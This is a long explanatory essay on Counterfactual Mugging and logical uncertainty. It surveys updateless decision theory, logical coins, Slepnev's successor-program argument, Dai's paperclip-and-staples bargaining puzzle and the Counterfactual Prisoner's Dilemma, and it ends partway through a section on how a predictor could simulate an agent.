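# Counterfactual Mugging with limited computation: why it is hard to analyse

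## What is Counterfactual Mugging, and where does computation enter it?

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. A being that can predict behaviour tosses a coin. The coin lands tails, so the being asks the agent for money. If the coin had landed heads, the being would have given the agent a much larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay when asked. The question is whether the agent should pay.

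*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the problem its name and its usual numbers. A predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega never lies, and it can work out what the agent would do on tails even when the coin lands heads. Later writers sometimes swap heads and tails, so it is safer to speak of the asking case, in which the predictor wants $100, and the reward case, in which it may pay $10,000.

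Nesov's setup rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it can't commit to paying in advance. Otherwise it could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused, which would make refusing cost more than paying. The deal also happens only once, so the agent can't be paying for the sake of its reputation or a later round. In a postscript, Nesov stipulates a deterministic coin, which lands the same way in practically every branch on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, so practically no copy of the agent gets the $10,000. Without this stipulation, the agent might tell itself that a copy of it is collecting the money in a parallel branch.

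A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. Here the agent acts only when asked for $100, and it can either pay or refuse, so there are two policies to compare.

| Policy | Asking case | Reward case | Expected value before the toss | Value once the agent knows it is in the asking case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
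| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than a policy of refusing, but once the coin has fallen and the agent is asked to pay, refusing leaves it $100 better off. The agent's preferences are the same as before, and it has only learned how the coin fell.

### Which theories pay

Causal decision theory rates an action by its effects. By the time the agent is asked to pay, the coin has landed and the $10,000 is out of reach, so the only effect of handing over $100 is losing it, and a causal agent refuses. Evidential decision theory rates an action by its expected value given that the agent takes it. It often disagrees with causal decision theory when a predictor is involved, because the agent's action is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Here, though, an evidential agent also refuses. It has already taken the toss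 into account and gives the reward case probability zero, so evidence that the predictor foresaw payment adds nothing to the expected value of paying.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace such failures to a habit the two theories share: each takes the observation as given and then looks for the best action. The alternative is to look for the best policy first and only then apply it to the observation. An agent that chooses among whole policies can always pick the one that imitates updating, if that happens to be best, whereas an agent that updates first cannot imitate every policy. So the policy-chooser never does worse, judged from before the observation. (Someone who has already seen tails may of course ask why that is still the right place to judge from.)

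An agent is *updateless* if it chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before an observation and keeps following that policy afterwards. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) turned this idea into a theory. It treats the agent as a program, S, which takes its memories and observations as input and must return an output. S has preferences about how certain other programs run, including its universe, and returns the output that best satisfies those preferences. Dai writes Counterfactual Mugging as one of these other programs, with a starting balance of $100. In the asking case, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. In the reward case, it calls the predictor, which works out what S would do if asked, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay". If S pays, it ends with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends with $100 in both,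 so paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

S never updates on the coin. Dai lets S disregard a program that never calls S on the input S has received and doesn't depend on S's output in any other way. In everyday situations, this has much the same effect as updating. In Counterfactual Mugging, S can't disregard the reward run, because the predictor inside it depends on what S returns when asked. So that run keeps its weight of one half, even though S knows the coin fell the other way. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues more bluntly that, by assumption, the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, the two have equal weight, and learning which one you are in changes nothing.

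The updateless answer depends on those earlier probabilities. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated this with a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability n and Omega with probability 1 − n, then a policy of paying gains 4,950(1 − n) dollars on average from Omega and forgoes 10,000n dollars from No-mega. Paying is better as long as n is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because it does not revise its weights on seeing who turned up. To justify paying, it must have considered No-mega less than about half as likely as Omega from the start. That seems reasonable for No-mega, but the advice to pay is only as good as the prior behind it, and a prior over mathematical facts is much harder to defend than a prior over which being will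 turn up.

### Reflective consistency

Another argument for paying appeals to reflective consistency. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it does not want to replace its way of deciding with another. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) posed the mugging with $1,000 and $1,000,000 and held that paying is the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expects many such offers and can rewrite itself will rewrite itself to pay. Yudkowsky conceded that his own decision theory, which handled several related puzzles, did not recommend paying. The agent already knows how the coin fell when it is asked to pay. It would have to decide as if it did not know, and Yudkowsky had no general algorithm for doing so.

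Causal decision theory fails the test. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal agent that is about to face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under causal decision theory, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate if it has not yet been copied, but leave its code alone and defect if it has. Even the rewrite made before copying covers only predictions that the agent's present choice can still causally influence. If the predictor copied the agent's source code last week, a causal agent sees no reason to change, since nothing it does now can affect that copy. The same would hold for a mugger working from an old copy. An updateless agent does not need the rewrite in either case.

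This argument shows that an agent would want, in advance, to be the kind that pays. It does not settle whether an agent that never got the chance to prepare should act as though it had. Nesov left that open, asking whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as "winning". Two readers disagreed in the comments, though neither made a mistake in arithmetic. One argued that if you want to be someone who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. The other replied that the coin had already landed and the chance of $10,000 was gone.

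### The same problem as a card game

Readers who find Omega implausible may prefer a game that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability b that the card is High. Alice loses b² dollars whichever card she has. Bob loses b² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − b)² dollars if it is High, so he minimises his average loss by stating exactly what he believes. They play once. Bob is in another room and cannot see Alice, but he is very good at reasoning about her.

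Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob will take any hidden card to be High, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws a High card. Her average loss under that policy is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. Hiding her card therefore costs her 25 cents when it is Low, which is the asking case in Counterfactual Mugging, and saves her 75 cents when it is High, which is the reward case. Bob is the predictor, and he needs only a good understanding of how Alice thinks.

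An agent that updates on drawing the Low card shows it. A commenter on the forum post *Is EDT correct?* raises this as a difficulty for evidential decision theory in particular, because the evidential agent seems to take the payoff that is better given the Low card and leave the selves that would have drawn High worse off.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

Bob will sometimes misjudge Alice, and any real predictor will sometimes be wrong. One might guess that this is where limited computing power does its damage. But mere unreliability is easy to handle. Let the predictor forecast payment with probability p for an agent that pays when asked, and with probability q for an agent that refuses. Before the toss:

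- paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 × p − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000p − 50 dollars;
- refusing is worth 0.5 × 10,000 × q = 5,000q dollars.

Paying is therefore better whenever p − q exceeds 0.01. A predictor that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which makes paying worth $4,450 and refusing worth $500. At 51% accuracy the figures are $2,500 and $2,450, so paying is still better, and the break-even accuracy is 50.5%. The 0.01 threshold is the price divided by the prize, so Yudkowsky's larger prize would lower it to 0.001. Refusing is better only when the forecast has almost nothing to do with the agent (p and q nearly equal), and then by at most $50.

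Dai states the same condition in words, saying that paying is right if it makes a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about the wider family of problems involving predictors, which do not need a perfect predictor. Their example is programmers who can foresee their system's choice with 90% accuracy.

The formula assumes that p and q are available. Someone with a long record of past predictions can estimate them. But if the agent and the predictor are both programs, whether the predictor's output correlates with the agent's choice is a mathematical question that the agent may be unable to answer. Dai saw this difficulty and set it aside, noting that agents are not logically omniscient (they do not know everything that follows from what they know) and leaving the estimates to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings were an open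 problem.

### Three quantities, and a coin that someone can compute

How hard this is to analyse depends on how much computing power the agent and the predictor each have, and on how hard the coin's outcome is to compute. In the standard problem, both have all the power they need, and no amount of thinking can reveal the coin's outcome.

A predictor with far more computing power than the agent can run the agent's whole deliberation and see the result. If they have about equal power, the predictor has to find a shorter way to reason about the agent, and it may not reach a conclusion in time. An agent with more power than the predictor might work out the forecast before choosing, and it is then hard to say what p and q would mean to the agent. It also matters how hard the coin is for each of them to compute. The agent might be able to compute the coin before it hears of the offer, only afterwards,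 or never, and the predictor might or might not know the outcome when it sets the terms.

The result of a coin that someone can compute is a mathematical fact. Uncertainty about it is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one knows but that one has not computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may have come from a coin toss they did not see, and they would have to look to learn how it landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and they have not worked that out. The second kind of uncertainty is logical, because they could resolve it by thinking alone.

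A *logical coin* is a mathematical fact, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, used in place of a coin toss. In a version of Nesov's problem that uses this coin, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the digit been odd. Writers disagree about whether an agent that has computed the digit should still pay.

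### Why Bayesian theory has no advice to give

Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent the uncertainty that this version requires. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 10^100th digit of pi is odd. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is odd, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues argue, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is odd as that 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner therefore assigns each outcome of a logical coin a probability of 1 or 0 from the beginning.

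The $4,950 figure assumes that each case has probability one half, but an ideal Bayesian never assigns those probabilities. If the digit is odd, it gives the reward case probability zero from the start, so it has always valued a policy of paying at −$100. If the digit is even, it is never asked to pay. Being updateless doesn't help, because it was never uncertain about the digit.

Bayesian theory also doesn't help an agent that really is ignorant. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice that involves no predictor. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian theory, the agent should calculate the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second otherwise. The agent almost certainly can't do this, because nobody knows a way to guess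 the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The theory doesn't specify what the agent should do if it can't calculate the digit. Yet it seems obvious that an agent that can do no better than chance on the digit should take the 0.6, since the first option is worth only about 0.5 to it.

Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory can recover only part of that intuition. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture (a famous unproved claim about prime numbers). They ask only that an agent facing an endless series of decisions learn to treat unpredictable digits as fair coins, though not necessarily by its first bet. This standard fits poorly with Nesov's problem, in which the deal happens once. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets a comparable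 standard for belief. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. They also point out that it is not a decision-making algorithm, so it can give sensible odds on the digit without settling what an agent should do when the predictor asks for money.

Omniscience causes a second problem when the environment contains a prediction of the agent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, option A gives a certain reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same choice, picks A, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows which option its program picks. If the program picks A, then B is worth 1 and the agent should pick B. If the program picks B, then B is worth 0 and the agent should pick A. So no deterministic agent can both know what it will choose here and choose the option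 it considers best. Counterfactual Mugging is a milder case because its predictor isn't designed to make the agent's beliefs about its own choice false, but the predictor's behaviour still depends on what the agent's program returns.

### Supposing mathematics otherwise

To compare its policies, the agent must also consider cases that did not occur. This is easy with an ordinary coin, because the agent can consistently suppose that the coin landed the other way and work out what follows. A *logical counterfactual* states what would be true if a mathematical fact were different, but there is no consistent scenario in which that fact is different. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies every statement. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the predictor pays" and "if the digit is even, the predictor does not pay" are both true. Conditional probability doesn't help either, because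 conditioning on something with probability zero means dividing zero by zero.

These statements also arise when a program reasons about its own action, even if the coin is an ordinary one. A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, so if a program in fact pays, asking what would happen if it refused means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Demski and Garrabrant note that an omniscient agent which knows its own source code must know its action before it weighs the alternatives, and that giving up omniscience does not by itself remove the difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways of making logical counterfactuals precise, one based on graphs of logical dependence and the other on searches for proofs, and found neither fully satisfactory.

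Under updateless decision theory, an agent does what its earlier self would have thought wisest. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might meet. A Bayesian agent meets this condition because its prior contains all the possibilities from the outset. A limited agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self may never have considered the mathematical fact on which the $100 now depends.

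## Should an agent pay after it has computed the coin?

The earlier self may also have foreseen which mathematical fact would matter but lacked the computing power to settle it. Nesov described such a case in September 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. The predictor tells the agent that it has computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and that the digit is 8. Because 8 is even, the predictor asks for the usual $100. If the digit had been odd, the agent could have received $10,000. The gamble looks the same as before to an agent that hasn't computed the digit, and a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. But an agent that has computed it knows that the reward requires an odd digit, which is mathematically impossible.

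Nesov challenged the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. The coin in the original problem was deterministic, so in a sense it couldn't have landed otherwise either. Nesov also suggested treating the position of the digit as the random element. The 10,001st digit is 5, so a predictor that chose between the two positions at random could have ended up in either case, and this choice replaces the coin toss. On this view, the logical version is essentially the original problem, and the agent should pay.

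A reader asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the fact concerned the 10,000th positive integer, or simply 0, instead of a digit of pi. An agent that can compute the digit in its head knows that the digit is even just as surely as it knows that 0 is even. Nesov answered that knowledge about a distant digit is easier to separate from everything else the agent knows, but held that the principle extends to facts as basic as whether 1 is even. Hardly anyone feels inclined to pay $100 because 0 is even. Someone who wants to pay in the pi case but not in the 0 case needs a reason to treat the two differently.

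### The weaker agent and its successor

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an agent that must settle on a way of deciding before it can compute the millionth digit of pi. It will be able to compute the digit by the time the predictor makes its offer. The agent initially thinks the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, so it wants its later self to pay. But the later self can prove which it is, so the predictor seems to be asking it for money because of a mathematical fact like 2 + 2 = 4.

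According to the entry on Counterfactual Mugging at LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent should commit itself to paying if it gets the chance beforehand, and they disagree only about an agent that never made the commitment. Slepnev's argument tries to get from the point of agreement to the disputed one:

1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment amounts to writing a successor program and leaving the decision to it.
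3. Suppose an AI has to write a program, P, that will face the logical mugging. The AI can't compute the digit. P can use as much computing power as it needs, and the AI collects whatever P wins or loses.
4. Only one fact about P matters, namely whether it pays when the predictor asks. The AI is therefore choosing a single bit.
5. Choosing "pay" has the same consequences as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other.
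6. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half values this bet at $4,950 and accepts it. So P should pay, even though P can prove that it is in the asking case.

If the AI would refuse in P's position, it wants a successor that decides differently from itself, so it is not reflectively consistent. Slepnev concluded that an AI that bets on digits of pi seems forced to keep its early odds on them permanently, much as an updateless agent keeps its early odds on a coin. Slepnev found this startling and asked for a way to avoid it. An earlier version of the argument ends with the suggestion that it may only show how odd it is to represent logical uncertainty by probabilities at all.

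Nesov challenged the claim that the AI supplies only one bit, arguing that P could compute the digit first and let its action depend on the result. A commenter, Tyrrell, pointed out that this gains nothing here. The predictor asks for money only if the digit has the losing parity, so once P is asked, it already knows everything it could learn from the computation. Slepnev at first conceded that Nesov's objection defeated the argument, then withdrew the concession.

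The opening premise is easier to doubt. One reader asked for a proof that an agent always does at least as well by acting as it would have committed itself to act. Another replied that no such proof could cover every environment, since a universe might punish agents for adding a commitment stage. A third thought the rule was much better than its rivals but hard to state formally. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the general question of when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

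If the premise holds, the argument does distinguish pi from 0. An AI that already knows that 0 is even when it writes P has no reason to make P pay. It has a reason to do so only when the coin depends on a fact it can't yet settle. Oddly, this means that whether a program should pay depends on its history. Two programs may know the same mathematics and hear the same request, yet one should pay and the other should refuse, because the AIs that wrote them were ignorant of different things.

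In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Slepnev summarised the conflict. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the coin should pay, and a "smart" agent, to which the coin is as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But a stupid agent that has to write a smart one will write one that pays. Which answer seems right may depend on what one wants a decision theory for. Slepnev thought that freezing the author's odds very likely answered the question "what kind of AI should I write?" correctly, but that Dai was asking the much harder question of which decision theory one should follow oneself.

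### A straight bet on the same digit

An AI could ensure that P pays by writing a P that never computes digits of pi, but this would waste money in other situations. Slepnev's notes therefore also require the agent to compute the digit before answering an ordinary bet on it, while still paying in the mugging.

Suppose the ordinary bet has the same stakes as the mugging, winning $10,000 on one parity and losing $100 on the other. For an author who thinks each parity is equally likely, the table gives the average value of each of three possible successors, assuming the predictor correctly foresees what that successor would do.

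| Successor | Straight bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Never computes the digit, accepts the bet, pays when asked | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Computes the digit, accepts only a winning bet, refuses when asked | $5,000 | $0 |
| Computes the digit before betting, pays when asked | $5,000 | $4,950 |

Computing the digit gains the agent only $50 here because the bet is so favourable that even an ignorant agent should take it. In a $100 bet at even odds, an ignorant agent expects to gain nothing, while an agent that computes the digit accepts half the time, wins whenever it accepts, and makes $50 on average.

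The bet and the mugging differ in when the offer arrives. Someone who offers a straight bet does so whatever the digit is, so the successor can compute the digit first and decline if it would lose. The predictor asks for $100 only when the digit has gone against the agent, and its payment in the other case depends on how the agent would respond to being asked. An agent that computes the digit and then refuses to pay therefore avoids the loss but also gives up the prize in the other case. P may calculate anything, provided that it still pays, so Slepnev's description of the right theory as one that refuses to calculate certain things is, strictly speaking, too strong. P must not let the result of this calculation change this choice, and the AI has to write that restriction into P without knowing which mathematical questions P will meet.

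### Paperclips, staples and feigned ignorance

Slepnev's argument grew out of a puzzle that Dai had posed a week earlier, in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent wakes up caring only about the number of paperclips in the universe. The predictor says that it has computed the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it has made a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and has put the agent in charge. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and put a staple maximiser in charge. The agent checks the digit and also finds that it is odd.

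Then a staples maximiser arrives and asks for control of the universe. It argues that before the agent knew the digit, it would have wanted a deal in which whichever of them got control would hand it to the other. The deal would have given the agent an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10, raising its average from 5 × 10^9 to 5 × 10^19. That is ten billion times better for the agent, and the deal is equally good for the staples maximiser. But to honour it now, the agent must give up every paperclip it could actually make in return for paperclips in a universe that would exist only if pi were different.

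This deal has the same structure as the logical mugging, except that a trading partner takes the place of the predictor's prize. It makes sense only if the staples maximiser would have handed over control had their positions been reversed. Several readers treated this as a premise of the story, since there is no point in trading with an agent if you know nothing about how it makes decisions.

Dai did not say who was right. If the staples maximiser is, then an agent should apparently honour the deals it would have made if it hadn't known some of the facts it knows. It is unclear how much ignorance the agent should pretend to. Dai asked what deal it would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the staples maximiser is wrong, it is hard to see why the agent should have accepted the deal before it computed the digit, and accepting looks plainly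 right at that point.

Dai gave a more practical version of the question. Two people are building an AI together and must agree on how much weight it should give each person's goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve either person, though in principle they could work some of this out by reasoning. They could fix the weights now, probably wrongly, or they could program both sets of goals into the AI separately and let it choose the weights by a formal rule for fair bargaining once it knows more. If the staples maximiser's reasoning is sound, they should instead consider bargaining as though they knew even less than they do now. One reader thought a single person with conflicting values faces the same choice, and took this as a reason to leave the conflict unresolved until one knows more, rather than merge the values into a fixed average.

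Another reader proposed that the agent go back only to the first moment when anyone makes a general commitment on its behalf. For an AI, that moment is when the programmers write it. If they know the first digit of pi and not the millionth, the AI should treat the first as settled and the millionth as open. This agrees with the successor argument, and it means the AI should treat 1 + 1 = 2 as settled. However, it also makes very large decisions depend on an accident. A paperclip maximiser should keep the universe if its programmers had happened to print out a million digits of pi, and give it away otherwise. A commenter on Slepnev's post had a related worry, that two updateless agents that would otherwise have cooperated might not do so because their makers fixed their preferences at different moments.

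In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski doubts that a natural stopping point exists. The agent has to be ignorant enough to pay, but it must know enough mathematics to understand the problem, or it will do something random.

### The case against paying

Nesov had defended paying in 2009. In replies to Dai and Slepnev in 2012, he built the most serious case for refusing.

An updateless agent works with a fixed collection of possible worlds, each with its own weight. When it sees a coin land, it learns where in the collection it is, but the world where the coin fell the other way stays in the collection and keeps its weight. A mathematical fact is different because it is the same in every world. All the worlds have the same digits of pi, so an agent that computes the digit learns that the collection never held a world in which the predictor pays out. On Nesov's account, an updateless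 agent therefore has no reward case to keep counting in the logical mugging, because the other possibility "doesn't exist and has zero value".

One commenter argued that this distinction is not sharp, using the example of a safe that contains the answer to an ordinary factual question and whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the mathematics. Nesov replied that the two still differ across the collection of worlds. Once you solve the problem, you know what every working calculator in every world will show, but the contents of the safe vary from world to world.

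Nesov also argued that updateless agents in different cases can coordinate in the present, using whatever knowledge they share. Nesov therefore thought a past commitment was the wrong model for what they do, since it can use only what the agent knew at the time. In the ordinary mugging, the agent in the asking case and its counterpart in the reward case share all their knowledge except how the coin fell. Each sets the coin's result aside, they arrive at the same joint strategy, and each then uses its own result to find out what that strategy tells it to do. The digit of pi is available to both sides, so they don't have to set it aside. A paperclip maximiser and a staples maximiser that both know the digit is odd will agree that only the odd case matters. The staples maximiser has nothing to offer in that case, so the paperclip maximiser keeps everything.

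Both arguments give P a good reason to refuse, but they give the AI that writes P much less reason to write a program that refuses. Dai pressed this point. Suppose the predictor explains the setup before it reveals the digit, when the agent can't yet compute it, and offers to replace the agent with one that will later hand over control. On the agent's current odds, accepting improves its prospects ten-billion-fold, so it is hard to see which decision theory would reject the offer, or on what grounds. Dai noted that both versions of updateless decision theory then under discussion ended up handing over control of the universe, though only one had to rewrite itself to do so.

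Nesov first asked why an agent should bind itself now if it could make the same decision later with more knowledge. The two reasons he could see were that the agent might expect to be short of computing power later, or might need to signal its intentions to others who couldn't follow its more complicated reasoning. Neither applies to Dai's agent, which will have all the computing power it needs. Nesov then conceded that he was confused and no longer knew the right decision.

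The effect of learning the digit troubled Nesov. The winner is the maximiser that gets control. If neither maximiser knows which of them has won, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both expect more if they agree in advance that the winner will hand over control. Once they know, the winner can have 10^10 or nothing, and the loser gets nothing and has nothing to bargain with. So learning the digit leaves each of them worse off than it expected to be, whatever the digit is. Nesov looked for a way to make the 10^20 attainable again. He imagined four agents, the actual winner and loser plus the winner and loser of the impossible case, who would know they were impossible. The four would agree on a strategy without using the digit, and then each would apply it using what it knew.

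Next he decided that nothing had gone wrong. The 10^20 can only go from a winner to a loser, he reasoned, and a winner might agree to give it away if it doesn't know it has won, but has no reason to once it knows. Knowledge therefore makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so the loser's prize disappears. He then edited the comment to say he had changed his mind back. In a comment on Slepnev's post, he admitted that he did not know how an agent should balance its valuations of a strategy before and after computing the digit, and said that for this puzzle the answer *seemed* to be to refuse.

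He had also wavered in 2009. At first he thought a person should pay, because updateless decision theory recommended it. Then he decided against paying, because a human brain probably stops caring about the other outcome once it learns which one is real. Finally he went back to trusting the theory, though he was still unsure whether the brain works that way. That doubt was about what people value and applies to an ordinary coin as well, while the doubts of 2012 are specific to coins that someone can compute.

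### How the predictor picked the digit

Slepnev also objected to keeping the money because about half of all logical coins come out in the agent's favour, so agents that pay do better over a reasonable range of predictors and digits. Slepnev admitted that bringing in other predictors was cheating, and Nesov agreed. Nesov argued that an agent that keeps everything does well on the problem as stated, because it gets the whole of whichever universe it controls. Dividing up all the possible universes at once is a different problem, and anyone who means that problem should say so. They eventually agreed that paying is right to the extent that one can't isolate the thought experiment from its other possible instances.

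How the predictor chose its digit therefore matters. A reader of Nesov's 2009 post complained that a predictor which already knew the 10,000th digit could reliably extract money. Nesov replied that the predictor isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. An ordinary coin toss provides a similar guarantee, because the predictor can't make a fair coin land tails. With a digit of pi, whoever poses the problem has to stipulate that independence. Let r be the probability that the predictor's selection method leads to a digit on which it asks for money. A policy of paying is then worth 10,000(1 − r) − 100r dollars, which is positive as long as r is below about 0.99. Paying can therefore be worthwhile even if the selection is unfair, but if the predictor searches for losing digits, r is 1 and an agent that pays loses $100.

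Participants in the discussion of Demski's post reached a similar view about much simpler coins. Suppose the predictor asks for money because the second prime number isn't 4. If it chose the statement "the second prime is 4" because the statement is false, the agent shouldn't pay, even if the agent was initially unsure whether it was true. But if the predictor used a process that was equally likely to pick a true statement, paying might be part of a policy that does well on average, even when the statement is a contradiction.

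Fair selection justifies paying by turning the logical coin back into an ordinary one. The agent then doesn't know which digit or statement the predictor would draw, and the other draws are real possibilities. Slepnev ruled out this justification by supposing that the agent cares about a single world, in which the predictor's program has the millionth digit of pi written into it and never uses any other. A commenter isolated Dai's puzzle in a similar way. The paperclip maximiser might cooperate because, in a large enough universe, similar games are played elsewhere with the roles reversed. The commenter ruled this out by having the maximiser care instead about pieces of paper that correctly state whether the millionth digit is odd or even, or about anything else tied to that digit. Pi is the same everywhere, so no other game has quite the roles it would need. With these changes, the author's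 odds again conflict with the successor's proof, and averaging over other games doesn't help.

### A version that asks in both cases

A variant of the ordinary mugging seems to offer a better argument for paying, because the agent that pays ends up with more money whichever way the coin lands. LessWrong credits Chris Leong and Slepnev with independently proposing this variant, called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. The predictor tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 either way. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after hearing the opposite result.

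| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on either result | $0 | $0 |

An agent that pays only on heads gets the same payoffs as in the original mugging. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that never pays gets nothing. But once an agent has seen heads, refusing leaves it $100 better off if its response to tails is held fixed. Agents that follow the rule "ignore whatever you would have done in cases that you know didn't happen" therefore end up with $9,900 less than agents that always pay, even in the case that did happen.

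This is a good argument against that rule, but it doesn't show that an agent should pay in the original mugging. Demski distinguishes two types of updateless reasoning. The symmetric version is an *all-upside* case, in which the agent that makes the choice also collects the gain. An agent that sees heads can pay for its own sake, on the grounds that if it pays on heads it would also have paid on tails, without caring about the world where the coin landed tails. The original mugging is a *mixed-upside* case, in which the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the agent's prior. Demski notes that one can build decision theories that get the all-upside cases right and leave the mixed-upside ones alone.

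The argument carries over well to a logical coin. Suppose the predictor announces the parity of the millionth digit of pi, asks for $100 either way, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on hearing the opposite parity. A policy of paying on either announcement nets $9,900 whether the digit is odd or even. The agent can see this without assigning odds to the digit, and computing the digit doesn't change it. Nesov's objection doesn't apply, because the agent receives the money in the actual world. Demski makes the same point about all-upside choices in general. It is unclear what an agent's real prior over mathematics is, so a choice that is good however the probabilities shift is much easier to justify.

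The symmetric version can't settle whether an agent should pay in the logical mugging. An agent could consistently pay in the symmetric version and refuse in the logical mugging, since only the logical mugging involves giving up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible case. Even the symmetric version assumes that the predictor can tell how an agent able to compute the digit would respond to being told the wrong parity.

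## What does the predictor simulate when the coin could not have landed otherwise?

Suppose the predictor's coin is the 10,001st decimal digit of pi, which is 5. An odd digit puts the agent in the reward case, so the predictor gives it $10,000 if it would have paid $100 had the digit been even. With an ordinary coin, the predictor could check this by running a copy of the agent and showing it tails. But a copy that computes the digit correctly will always get 5, so there is no consistent situation in which it gets an even number.

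One commenter concluded that the logical mugging is not well defined for an agent that verifies the digit. The predictor needs to know what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, but a correct check would show that it is odd. The predictor could instead ask what the agent would do if its check malfunctioned, but that is a question about an agent with reason to doubt its own faculties. If the agent never checks, the predictor can avoid the problem by lying to it about the digit.

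Like ordinary logic, the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't help the predictor. It evaluates the consequences of a supposition in the possible worlds where that supposition is true, and if there are no such worlds, every consequence holds trivially. Soares and Fallenstein met a similar problem when they tried to formalise updateless decision theory. They asked which laws of logic a deterministic program would break if it returned something other than its actual output, and how that would affect other programs. They were not sure that these questions were meaningful.

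The argument that an agent should write a successor that pays assumes that the predictor has an answer. Several proposals would supply one, but they differ on which agents get the $10,000.

### Replace the digit inside the agent's code

Nesov's proposal, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, starts from a small program. Pi(n) is a procedure that computes the nth digit of pi.

```
if (Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100")
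```

This program never pays when the predictor really asks, because the predictor asks only if the digit is even. But if the predictor runs it with n = 10,001, the program computes 5 and pays. A predictor that ran agents unaltered would therefore give the program $10,000 for a willingness to pay that it doesn't have.

Nesov's predictor instead replaces the test with the value it would have if the digit were even:

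```
if (false) then Give("$100")
```

The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing. An agent that pays whenever the predictor asks still pays after the alteration and gets the $10,000. Nesov saw the alteration as the same operation the predictor performs with an ordinary coin, where it replaces the agent's knowledge of how the coin fell.

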